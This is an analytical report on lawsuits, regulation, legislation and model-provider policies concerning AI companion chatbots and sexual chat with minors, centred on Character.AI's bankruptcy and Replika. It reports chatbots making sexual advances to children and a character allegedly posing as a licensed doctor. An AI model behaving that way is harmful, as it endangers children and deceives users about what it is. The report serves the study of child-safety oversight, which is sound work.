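Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, accusing it of unfair and deceptive conduct towards consumers. The suit alleges that the company promised children would be safe while its chatbots made sexual advances towards them and took part in sexual role play with them. A state can bring such a case without a bereaved family as plaintiff, and it can ask a court to change how the service works for all users.

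The complaint says that Character.AI relied entirely on the ages users gave until late 2025, and that it tracked use by age group, including users who had said they were under 13. If that is right, the company knew that some users were below its minimum age because they had told it so. It also had reason to expect young children because some of its characters came from programmes made for them, such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

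Kentucky also disputes that the November 2025 ban on open-ended chat for under-18s worked. It alleges that children could still reach the chat by entering a false birth date, and that *60 Minutes* researchers logged in with a false age after the company announced the change. Under-18s could also still use a separate feature called Stories, in which users choose a scenario for AI characters to act out. Kentucky alleges that some of these stories depict explicit and romantic relationships.

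These allegations rely partly on the other evidence. Kentucky's complaint retells the Garcia and Peralta complaints and cites Common Sense Media's tests, so the same few chats and assessments appear in several legal documents. The state's own findings may be stronger, but some passages describing company records and chats are blacked out in the public version.

Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued Character.AI by mid-October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court notice from a coalition of states. Several other states had investigated the company and found possible violations, including minors' exposure to sexual content and insufficient age checks. They had tried to negotiate terms but could not reach agreement before the company filed for bankruptcy.

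### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before any of these lawsuits. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority found that Luka asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did nothing to check their age, and that it did not block even users who said they were minors. The authority also cited app-store reviews complaining of sexually inappropriate replies.

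Replika restricted its romantic features that month, and Mills reports that some users grieved over the change in their companions. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for inadequate age verification, for processing personal data without a sufficient legal basis and for failing to explain clearly how it used the data. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were deficient.

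This is firmer evidence than a complaint because a regulator investigated and reached a decision. But the decision concerned data protection, so the regulator did not have to establish how many minors had received sexual replies or whether the replies had harmed them. Such a case is easier to bring because a regulator can act on a missing age check before a family has to prove what happened to a particular child.

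### Complaints to regulators and cases brought by them

In January 2025, three organisations sent the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, a 67-page complaint about Luka's Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and manipulative sales tactics. Anyone can file such a complaint to ask the FTC to investigate, whereas a complaint filed by the FTC itself is a formal accusation. The Replika complaint should therefore not be counted as an FTC case against Luka.

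The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, and receiving one doesn't mean a company is accused of breaking the law.

States have also acted over other harms. Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May 2026 over a Character.AI character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares one of California's allegations to Kentucky's claim that Character.AI had subjected the public to an uncontrolled experiment without adequate safeguards. The Pennsylvania case and Phillips's comparison are not evidence about sexual chat with minors.

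### Recurring failures and an untested standard

In both the Replika and Character.AI cases, the operator allegedly relied on users to state their age, or did not ask at all, and then failed to act on the information it did have. Replika let people continue after they said they were minors. Character.AI allegedly knew from its own records that children were using the service while its chatbots sent them sexual replies.

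The sexual content also came from the operator's own system. Kentucky uses this to argue that Character Technologies can't rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. User-made characters complicate the argument, because another user may have written the description that steered the model towards sex. But the model still generated the reply, and the operator could have filtered it.

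Operators mostly tightened their controls after legal trouble began. Replika restricted romance in the same month as the Italian order. Character.AI announced limits for teenagers less than two months after Garcia sued, and the ban on open-ended chat about six weeks after the three suits filed in September 2025. The timing suggests that the controls were possible earlier, but it doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes, since the press, legislators and safety groups were also pressing Character.AI.

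None of this establishes how much protection would have been enough. Suppose an operator uses a face scan that lets through 2% of 17-year-olds and a filter that misses 5% of sexual replies. A trial could have produced expert evidence on whether a careful company would accept those error rates, and a judgment that other operators could study. The settlements ended particular families' claims, and may have compensated them, but left that standard of care largely untested. Italy's decision addresses the lack of an age check more clearly than it addresses how good a check has to be.

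### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets. In a court filing the next day, the company said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had helped leave it unable to generate enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

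Character.AI's business costs seem to have been a larger problem than its legal costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company described its legal costs as enormous but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

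These explanations do not single out the cost of protecting children, and the legal costs arose partly from alleged failures to protect them. Age checks alone are unlikely to explain losses on this scale. The service had 12 million monthly users, according to a Justice Department filing in the case. Checking each of them once at about 6p, the median price British services paid, would have cost about £720,000, far less than a single month's loss. That figure excludes subscriptions lost when users refused a check or when teenagers lost access to chat, and those losses could have been larger.

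The bankruptcy is therefore evidence that a popular companion service can lose a lot of money even before it has shown that its controls work. Other operators can't use it as proof that safety is unaffordable.

### What happens to the chats

The company's most sensitive assets are its users' conversations, which state officials say include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). Character Technologies argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data to a buyer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that a chatbot had told users their conversations would stay private (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

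The Trustee asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on what data the company could sell and on what terms. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), on the news site anoni.net. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November. Two days later, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale of the app and its data.

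Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed sale initially put no privacy limits on the buyer. But Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. Adults' accounts and chat histories would transfer with the service so that adults could keep using it.

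This promise depends on the same age information criticised in the lawsuits. By March 2025, Americans had created more than 21.6 million accounts, and over 2.1 million of them, about 10%, listed an age under 18. The states argue that many other minors' accounts probably list an adult age. If just 5% of the remaining accounts belonged to minors, close to a million minors' accounts would count as adult. Character.AI's newer age-inference software may have found some of them.

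The sale also includes models that Character.AI fine-tuned on users' chats. Jones argues that deleting minors' conversations would not necessarily remove what the models had learned from them. The states asked the court to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. They cited FTC cases, including a 2022 order that required the weight-loss company WW to destroy models built with data from children under 13. A similar order would take away much of what the buyer is paying for.

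If the company deletes all the conversations before an independent auditor has sampled them, it will probably destroy the best evidence of how often its chatbots sent sexual replies to minors.

### The auction and the December hearing

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. A year earlier it had demanded that the service remove Disney characters, partly because some chatbots were allegedly "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children. The licence does not include the app or users' chats.

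A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition opened the bidding for the app and data at $10 million. Its owners had formed it the day before Character.AI named it in court. The judge let it open the auction on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Character.AI identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

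Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, will be entitled to buy the service if the deal falls through. The judge still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would then get the service without most of its past liabilities, and people with unsettled claims would generally have to seek money from what remains of the old company. The buyer would still be responsible for harm its own conduct causes after the sale.

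The states want any buyer to use age checks that go beyond a stated birth date and to restrict minors' open-ended chats. They point out that the current ban is voluntary. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the new owner could later reopen chat to teenagers unless the court makes maintaining those standards a condition of the sale or a law requires it.

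## What the law expects of operators

Until recently, an American operator's main legal risk was a lawsuit after a child had been harmed. Statutes now set out what operators must do about users' ages, sexual content or both. If the sale of Character.AI closes around 31 December 2026 as planned, a New York law on chatbots and minors will apply to the new owner the next day. Most of a new California law takes effect in July 2027.

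### Duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people. To win compensation from a company for negligence, a claimant usually has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, that the company failed to take these precautions, and that this failure caused the harm. The details vary between countries and American states.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest of these to prove against a companion operator today. Journalists, safety groups and families have documented sexual replies to teenagers, and many operators hold birth dates that show minors use their services. The claimant doesn't have to show that the company could have predicted which child would be harmed.

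Causation is harder to prove. A court asks whether the harm would have happened even if the operator had taken the precaution. If a 15-year-old would have passed an age check with his father's licence, or switched to an app that doesn't check ages, the missing check may have made no difference.

American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

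Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has 100,000 accounts registered to adults, 5,000 of which belong to minors. Checking every user's age costs $8,000 and drives away 2,000 adults, each worth $60 to the operator, so the total burden is $128,000. The check keeps out 4,500 of the minors. If one in 1,000 of those would otherwise have suffered harm valued at $50,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $225,000, and omitting it is negligent. If only 1,000 of the accounts belonged to minors, the same check would prevent an expected loss of $45,000, and the operator could argue that it wasn't worth the cost.

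Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody has good figures for how often sexual chat harms a minor. But an operator's legal position can depend on a number it has never measured, as the example shows.

An operator also can't defend a weak age check simply by showing that its rivals use the same one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although few tugs had them at the time. He reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

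A general duty of care can be applied to new technology, but operators may learn what it requires only after a child has come to harm. A statute can be more definite, prescribing either a method or a result. A prescribed method, such as checking a document, is easy to audit but may become outdated. A prescribed result, such as no sexual replies to minors, lets operators choose the method but may be impossible to guarantee. In many American states, breaking a safety statute also helps a claimant prove negligence.

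### How much an operator must know about age

Many child-safety rules apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor. The weakest standard, actual knowledge, is met only when the operator really knew, which gives operators a reason not to ask users their age. The federal children's privacy law uses this standard for general-audience services, though that law covers the data of children under 13, not sexual content. California's first companion law, SB 243, also protects only users the operator knows are minors.

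Wilful disregard is a somewhat stricter standard because a company can't avoid liability by ignoring obvious evidence. California's consumer privacy law, for example, treats a business that wilfully disregards a customer's age as if it knew the customer's age. A related test is whether the operator had reason to believe the user was a minor. Most American companion laws use that wording, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

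These standards leave unclear what counts as knowledge. If a user writes "I'm 13" and the software stores the message, the operator has the information even if no employee has read it. A claimant could more easily show that the operator had reason to believe the user was a minor than that it actually knew.

A duty of reasonable age determination requires the operator to make an effort to find out users' ages. The strictest laws require it to verify the age of everyone who wants to use the service or reach the restricted content. As of February 2026, no US state required upfront age verification for general access to AI, according to a survey of state laws by the age-check industry's trade body, AVPA (2026).

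| Law | Status | Duty to find out ages | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children's privacy law | In force since 2000 | Actual knowledge, unless the service is aimed at children | More than $50,000 per violation |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Actual knowledge | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly from July 2027 | Determine age, or protect all users | Suits by prosecutors and by children who suffer harm |
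| New York S9051 | From January 2027 | Reasonable age check before offering restricted features | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| US GUARD Act | Bill, on the Senate calendar | Verify every companion user | Up to $250,000 per violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Pornography duties in full force since July 2025 | Highly effective check before pornography | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
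| Australian codes | In force for companions since March 2026 | Age check, or no sexual content | Up to A$49.5 million |

### California's move from known minors to all users

SB 243 covers much less sexual content than its reputation suggests. The California Legislature's text requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from producing sexually explicit pictures or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". A written sexual scene between a chatbot and a 15-year-old may include neither, so the law may not require operators to prevent it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

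Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same year. It would have banned offering minors a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of sexually explicit interactions with a child, among other harms, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Because a language model's replies vary by chance, an operator could hardly prove that its chatbot was incapable of such interactions. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, Newsom objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI, which he feared would amount to a ban for minors.

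Newsom signed the compromise, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026), operators can either determine each user's age, starting with the age signals that a separate California law requires phones and app stores to provide, or give every user the protections meant for children.

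An operator that admits minors must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from engaging in "obscene matter" with a child or expressing romantic interest in the child. American law defines obscenity narrowly, so much explicit writing falls outside it. The rule on romance covers much of that writing because it applies before a story becomes sexual. A sexual story about two characters other than the chatbot and the child might still comply with both rules.

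SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors. The deletion has no July start date, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so the old protections may lapse six months before most of the new ones begin.

The law requires risk assessments, documented safeguards and independent audits. Operators that exclude minors are exempt from most of these duties, but they must publish a description of how they check ages. An earlier draft would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Legislators replaced that duty with the current requirements and removed a provision for punitive damages.

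### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's S9051, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is stricter about content. It bars operators from offering minors 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate sexually explicit conduct". The word "describe" seems to cover text, but the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes its definition of that conduct from a federal law written for images, in which "graphic" depends on what a viewer can see. Courts may have to decide how that definition applies to a story.

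Other prohibitions in the list make this uncertainty less important. With a minor, the chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional human character, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, or reuse personal details from an earlier session. An operator that complied would have removed most of the features that define a companion, so a romance with a minor would have little chance of becoming sexual.

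The law covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, which includes general assistants. Chatbots limited to customer service, technical help or a company's internal work are exempt.

Its rules on age let an operator offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the person is not a "covered minor". Although a covered minor is defined as someone the operator actually knows is under 18, an operator that never asks cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know a user's age, because it has not made the required determination. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to the same combination in an earlier draft, saying that the two standards conflict and would force adults through age checks.

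Until the state attorney general issues detailed rules, the operator's age-check method must reasonably guard against circumvention. The operator can rely on a stated age only when someone says they are a minor. It must offer more than one kind of check, including one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires keeping it.

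Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The remedies include damages, destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, and up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by message, conversation or user. If each sexual reply counted as a violation, 40 replies to one teenager could cost the operator up to $1 million.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the New York law the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country, while Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit policy group, pointed out that several of its categories are broad or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her criticism applies more to the ban on flattery than to the ban on sexual content. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over a user's safety, but the final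 text dropped that limit (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* would require operators to verify every companion user's age and exclude all minors, even from innocent conversations. Senators introduced it in October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee reported a rewritten version, which is still the current Senate text, on 11 May 2026. No report of a floor vote had appeared by early December, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

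The committee's rewrite changed who would face age checks and what would count as an offence.

| | Original bill, October 2025 | Committee version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of almost any open-ended chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Sexual offence | Offering a chatbot that risks soliciting or encouraging minors to take part in sexual conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or erotically describes it to them |
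| State of mind | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The new offence is narrower in one way, because a risk of solicitation is no longer enough. But it clearly covers erotic text, and it still applies to all open-ended chatbots. Reckless disregard broadly means ignoring a known, serious risk. An operator whose own tests showed frequent sexual replies to minors would therefore be in a worse position than one whose filter failed unexpectedly.

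Under the bill, operators would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved they were adults, then repeat the check periodically. The repeat checks would catch some minors who had taken over an adult's account. Operators could use bank records, identity documents or another commercially reasonable method, but could not rely on a typed birth date alone.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April, keeps the broader original wording and the $100,000 fines. The House and Senate would have to agree on one text before the bill could become law.

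Several other federal bills address the same problem. Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee unanimously approved the act in August. The committee advanced four proposals that day, some of them about chatbots, and several senators called a package the House had already passed "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

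In November, senators hoped to pass child-safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the measure in that bill would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. It isn't a substitute for the GUARD Act's age checks.

Federal law could also weaken the state rules. The GUARD Act would leave equally protective state laws in place, but a draft Senate bill from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Technology companies are also lobbying the states over definitions. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they were trying to have some of their key products exempted.

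### The British test and its gap for text

The UK's Online Safety Act requires highly effective age assurance for pornography but sets no maximum error rate. Ofcom judges a check by four criteria:

- Technical accuracy is how well the method determines age under test conditions.
- Robustness is how well it works in real use, including against simple tricks a child might try.
- Reliability is whether it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
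- Fairness is whether it avoids bias between groups, such as higher error rates for people with darker skin.

A service has to meet all four. A face scan with excellent laboratory results would fall short if a child could pass it with a photograph. Without a numerical limit, though, two operators could have very different false acceptance rates and both argue that their checks were highly effective.

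The Act's largest gap for companion AI is that its definitions of pornographic content exclude text-only material, even with emoji added, whether the service publishes it or users share it. The pornography duties therefore require highly effective age checks for a companion that generates pornographic pictures, but not for one that only writes equally explicit scenes.

One-to-one chatbots can also fall outside the Act. Ofcom says the Act covers a chatbot if people can share characters or generated content with other users, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornographic content. Character.AI meets the first condition because it has public characters. An app where each user talks privately to a text-only companion may meet none of the three.

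In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. These duties would help against material that sexualises children, but they would not cover ordinary erotic text, which is lawful between a chatbot and an adult. To cover it, Parliament would also have to change the exemption for text or create a separate duty for companion chatbots.

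### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes address the problem more directly. Industry bodies drafted them, and in September 2025 eSafety registered the ones that apply to companions, making them enforceable from 9 March 2026. An operator must either prevent its companion from generating sexually explicit material or use appropriate age assurance before allowing it, and a user's own declaration of age is not enough by itself.

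Australia's rules also cover strong sexual writing, so an operator can't avoid them by removing pictures. But the word "appropriate" in those rules is as open to interpretation as "highly effective".

The EU relies on more general laws. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for adult content such as pornography. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that distributes users' material to the public. A library of shared characters may fit that definition, while a private conversation with a chatbot probably doesn't.

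The EU's AI Act applies to the chatbot itself and prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A regulator could use this prohibition against a companion that manipulated children into sexual role play, but it would have to prove both the distortion and the actual or likely harm.

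### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

American age-check laws also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

The outcome depended on how closely the Court examined the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. In 2004 the Court had used this test to block an earlier federal law, partly because filtering software on home computers might protect children while restricting adults less.

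In *Paxton*, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes checking age by ordinary means. In his view, adults have no right to avoid such a check, so the burden on them is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Texas law should have had to pass strict scrutiny because it restricted, based on content, speech that adults have a right to see.

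The ruling strongly supports a law that requires age checks only for explicit chat. The Texas formula would be awkward to apply to companions, because it depends on whether a third of the material is sexual, and a chatbot has no fixed library to measure.

New York's law is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it also restricts flattery, personal opinions and simulated friendship, none of which is obscene for minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from them. An operator could argue that an affectionate chatbot deserves the same protection. The state could reply that it is regulating a product's design rather than speech. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in the Garcia case, but she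 left open whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

If a court struck down the ban on flattery, the ban on sexual content could survive, because New York's law lets courts remove an invalid part and keep the rest.

### Privacy and access to information

Even a constitutional age check can seriously harm users' privacy. An adult who talks to a companion about sex may not want a face scan or passport linked to that conversation. Critics fear that some people will give up lawful speech to stay anonymous, and that their identity records will leak if they do comply. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age.

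Supporters reply that an outside company can confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on a name. New York's requirements for deletion and for an alternative to government identification also reduce the risk, but users still have to trust the company to delete their data.

Some critics would rather leave the decision to families. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas carried over from social media, and recommends transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. Even a federal bill built around parents has drawn criticism, from Mullin (2026) in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

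Parental controls let operators avoid collecting every adult's identity, but they work only if a parent knows about the app, and many don't. They are better suited to a service that admits teenagers than to one that offers explicit role play.

Teenagers also have an interest in access to information. A company facing $25,000 penalties may block questions about contraception or sexual orientation along with sexual role play. The Business Council of New York State made a similar argument about schoolwork, warning that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew their tools. California's SB 1119 partly addresses this concern by protecting age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A rule limited to explicit content would give companies less reason to block such information than New York's full list does.

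### Which errors would break the law

Laws that require a result differ in practice from laws that require reasonable steps when a good system fails. For example, a 16-year-old might pass a well-run age check as an adult and receive sexual replies, or a user registered as 15 might receive a sexual reply despite carefully tested filters. The table gives the most likely reading of each law in these two cases, though courts have not yet ruled on most of these questions.

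| Law | 16-year-old passes as an adult | Registered 15-year-old gets a sexual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No breach if the check was reasonable | No breach if the filters were reasonable |
| California SB 1119 | No breach if the operator followed the age rules | No breach if the measures were reasonable |
| New York S9051 | No breach if the method was reasonable | Probably a breach |
| GUARD Act, if passed | No breach if the check was reasonable | Breach if the service is a companion |
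| UK pornography duties, pictures | No breach if the check was highly effective | Depends on whether children could normally reach such content |
| UK pornography duties, text only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Australian codes | No breach if the check was appropriate | Depends on whether the safeguards were appropriate |

None of these laws requires an age check that never fails. New York comes closest to requiring that known minors never receive sexual content, because it prohibits features that generate sexual output "at any point" in a conversation with a known minor. An operator could still argue that a single filter failure isn't a design feature. The GUARD Act would instead require that no user identified as a minor can reach a companion at all.

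This combination makes it legally safer for operators to exclude teenagers, even where a well-designed teen mode might expose fewer minors to sexual content. Under New York's law, an operator that admits a 15-year-old risks a penalty each time its filter fails. If it instead excludes minors but wrongly accepts the same teenager after a reasonable check, it probably has a defence.

The laws that require reasonable steps leave regulators and courts to decide how many errors are acceptable. California's audits could give them some evidence, since auditors must describe the tests an operator used to see whether its safeguards worked. The first audits of existing services are due by 1 January 2029, and operators only have to publish a high-level summary.

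## Controls held by model providers, app stores and device makers

Most laws on sexual chat with minors put the duty on the operator. Other companies, many of them larger and better staffed, also have some control. A model provider processes the messages, and an app store or device maker may know the age of the phone's owner, but normally none of them has both pieces of information.

### What a model provider receives

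When a 15-year-old writes to a character in an app that rents its model from a provider, the operator's server sends the provider the message, the recent conversation and the operator's instructions, all under the operator's account. The provider's computers generate the reply, so the provider can examine everything the model receives and produces.

An operator's request to a model provider doesn't normally identify the person who typed the message. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that operators add a "safety identifier", made by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that is hard to reverse. The identifier lets OpenAI link one person's messages without learning their name. It doesn't include the person's age, and operators don't have to send it.

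The model provider has no sign-up page where it could ask users their age. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which now govern business use of xAI's models, the provider has no direct contract with the operator's users, and the operator is liable for what those users do.

A model provider can train the model to refuse certain requests by default, which affects every operator that uses the model unmodified. It can also filter messages and replies as they pass through, monitor an operator's traffic for patterns, and suspend the operator's account.

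### What the four large providers allow

The providers differ most on sexual text for adults. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans "erotic chats" for everyone. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content created for pornography or sexual gratification, though Google may make exceptions for artistic or educational work.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" and exposing minors to "age-inappropriate content", including sexual content, but do not generally ban sexual text for adults. SpaceXSI (2026) prohibits sexualising or exploiting children and depicting people's likenesses pornographically, but not erotic writing in general.

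Google has the strictest rules on products that minors use. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar operators from using the API in any service "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18". Taken literally, the terms prohibit a companion popular with teenagers from running on Gemini, however good its teen mode.

OpenAI and Anthropic allow products that serve minors, with extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires reasonable steps to keep content age-appropriate, which may include filters, monitoring and, where appropriate, age assurance. Anthropic lists similar measures.

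| Provider | Sexual text for adults | Products used by minors | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban | Allowed with safeguards | Possible audits, warnings, suspension |
| Anthropic | Banned | Allowed with safeguards | Monitoring, periodic audits, suspension |
| Google | Banned if made for sexual gratification, with exceptions | Not allowed through the API | Logs paid traffic for a limited time to detect violations |
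| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No general ban | No separate rules in its acceptable use policy | May monitor, block messages or replies, and suspend |

Anthropic can enforce its ban on erotic chat by checking only the text of conversations. A provider that allows erotica only for adults also needs to know the user's age, and the operator may be the only one who has it.

A model provider that tried to infer age from conversations would have the same difficulty as an operator. When few users are minors, even a fairly accurate system can flag more adults than minors.

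Google's rule on minors avoids this problem because it applies to the app instead of the individual user. A reviewer can see from an app's advertising, characters and audience surveys that teenagers are likely to use it. But an operator that tells Google its app is for adults, and relies on a typed birth date to keep minors out, may go unnoticed unless someone checks the app.

### Monitoring and suspension

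According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, software sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an operator's requests repeatedly exceed a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends the operator a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the operator's access to the model.

OpenAI can also block a single safety identifier, so that one person's conduct doesn't get a whole app cut off. It says it currently uses these blocks for suspicious biology and chemistry requests. It could also use them to stop sexual chat by minors, although a block would be a poor remedy on an app that admits teenagers. Telling the operator that a user seems to be 14 would be more useful, because the operator could then move the account into a teen mode.

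Privacy settings can limit monitoring. SpaceXSI normally deletes conversations within 30 days, but customers can choose "zero data retention", under which it keeps no logs for any purpose, including safety. It could still filter messages as they pass through, but it couldn't review a month of role play later. OpenAI requires zero retention before an operator processes personal data from children under 13. This protects children's privacy but leaves OpenAI with less evidence if something goes wrong.

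Model providers have acted against operators before. In 2021, OpenAI found that players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game built on its GPT-3 model, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's maker, Latitude, to stop it. Latitude added a filter that also caught innocent phrases, such as one about an eight-year-old laptop, and players protested. Latitude later moved the game to models from other providers.

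In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of a talking teddy bear, after the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics with testers. FoloToy withdrew the toy and put it back on sale later that month.

Both cases show that a provider can force a quick response. In the first, the provider's monitoring found the problem, and in the second, an outside group found it by testing a toy. Suspension is limited as a control because an operator can change providers, as Latitude did. The provider then loses revenue, so it has a commercial reason to be lenient with a large customer.

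Contracts also shift the cost of failure to the operator. One version of OpenAI's *Business terms* requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sues over the customer's application. A family can still sue the provider, as Megan Garcia sued Google.

### Tools for operators

An operator that wants to protect teenagers can get much of the software free. OpenAI's moderation tool scores text for several kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that one category covers sexual content involving people under 18. That category applies to the people described in the text, so it may miss a 15-year-old user playing an adult character. The operator would have to use the general score for sexual content and apply a stricter limit to accounts it knows belong to minors.

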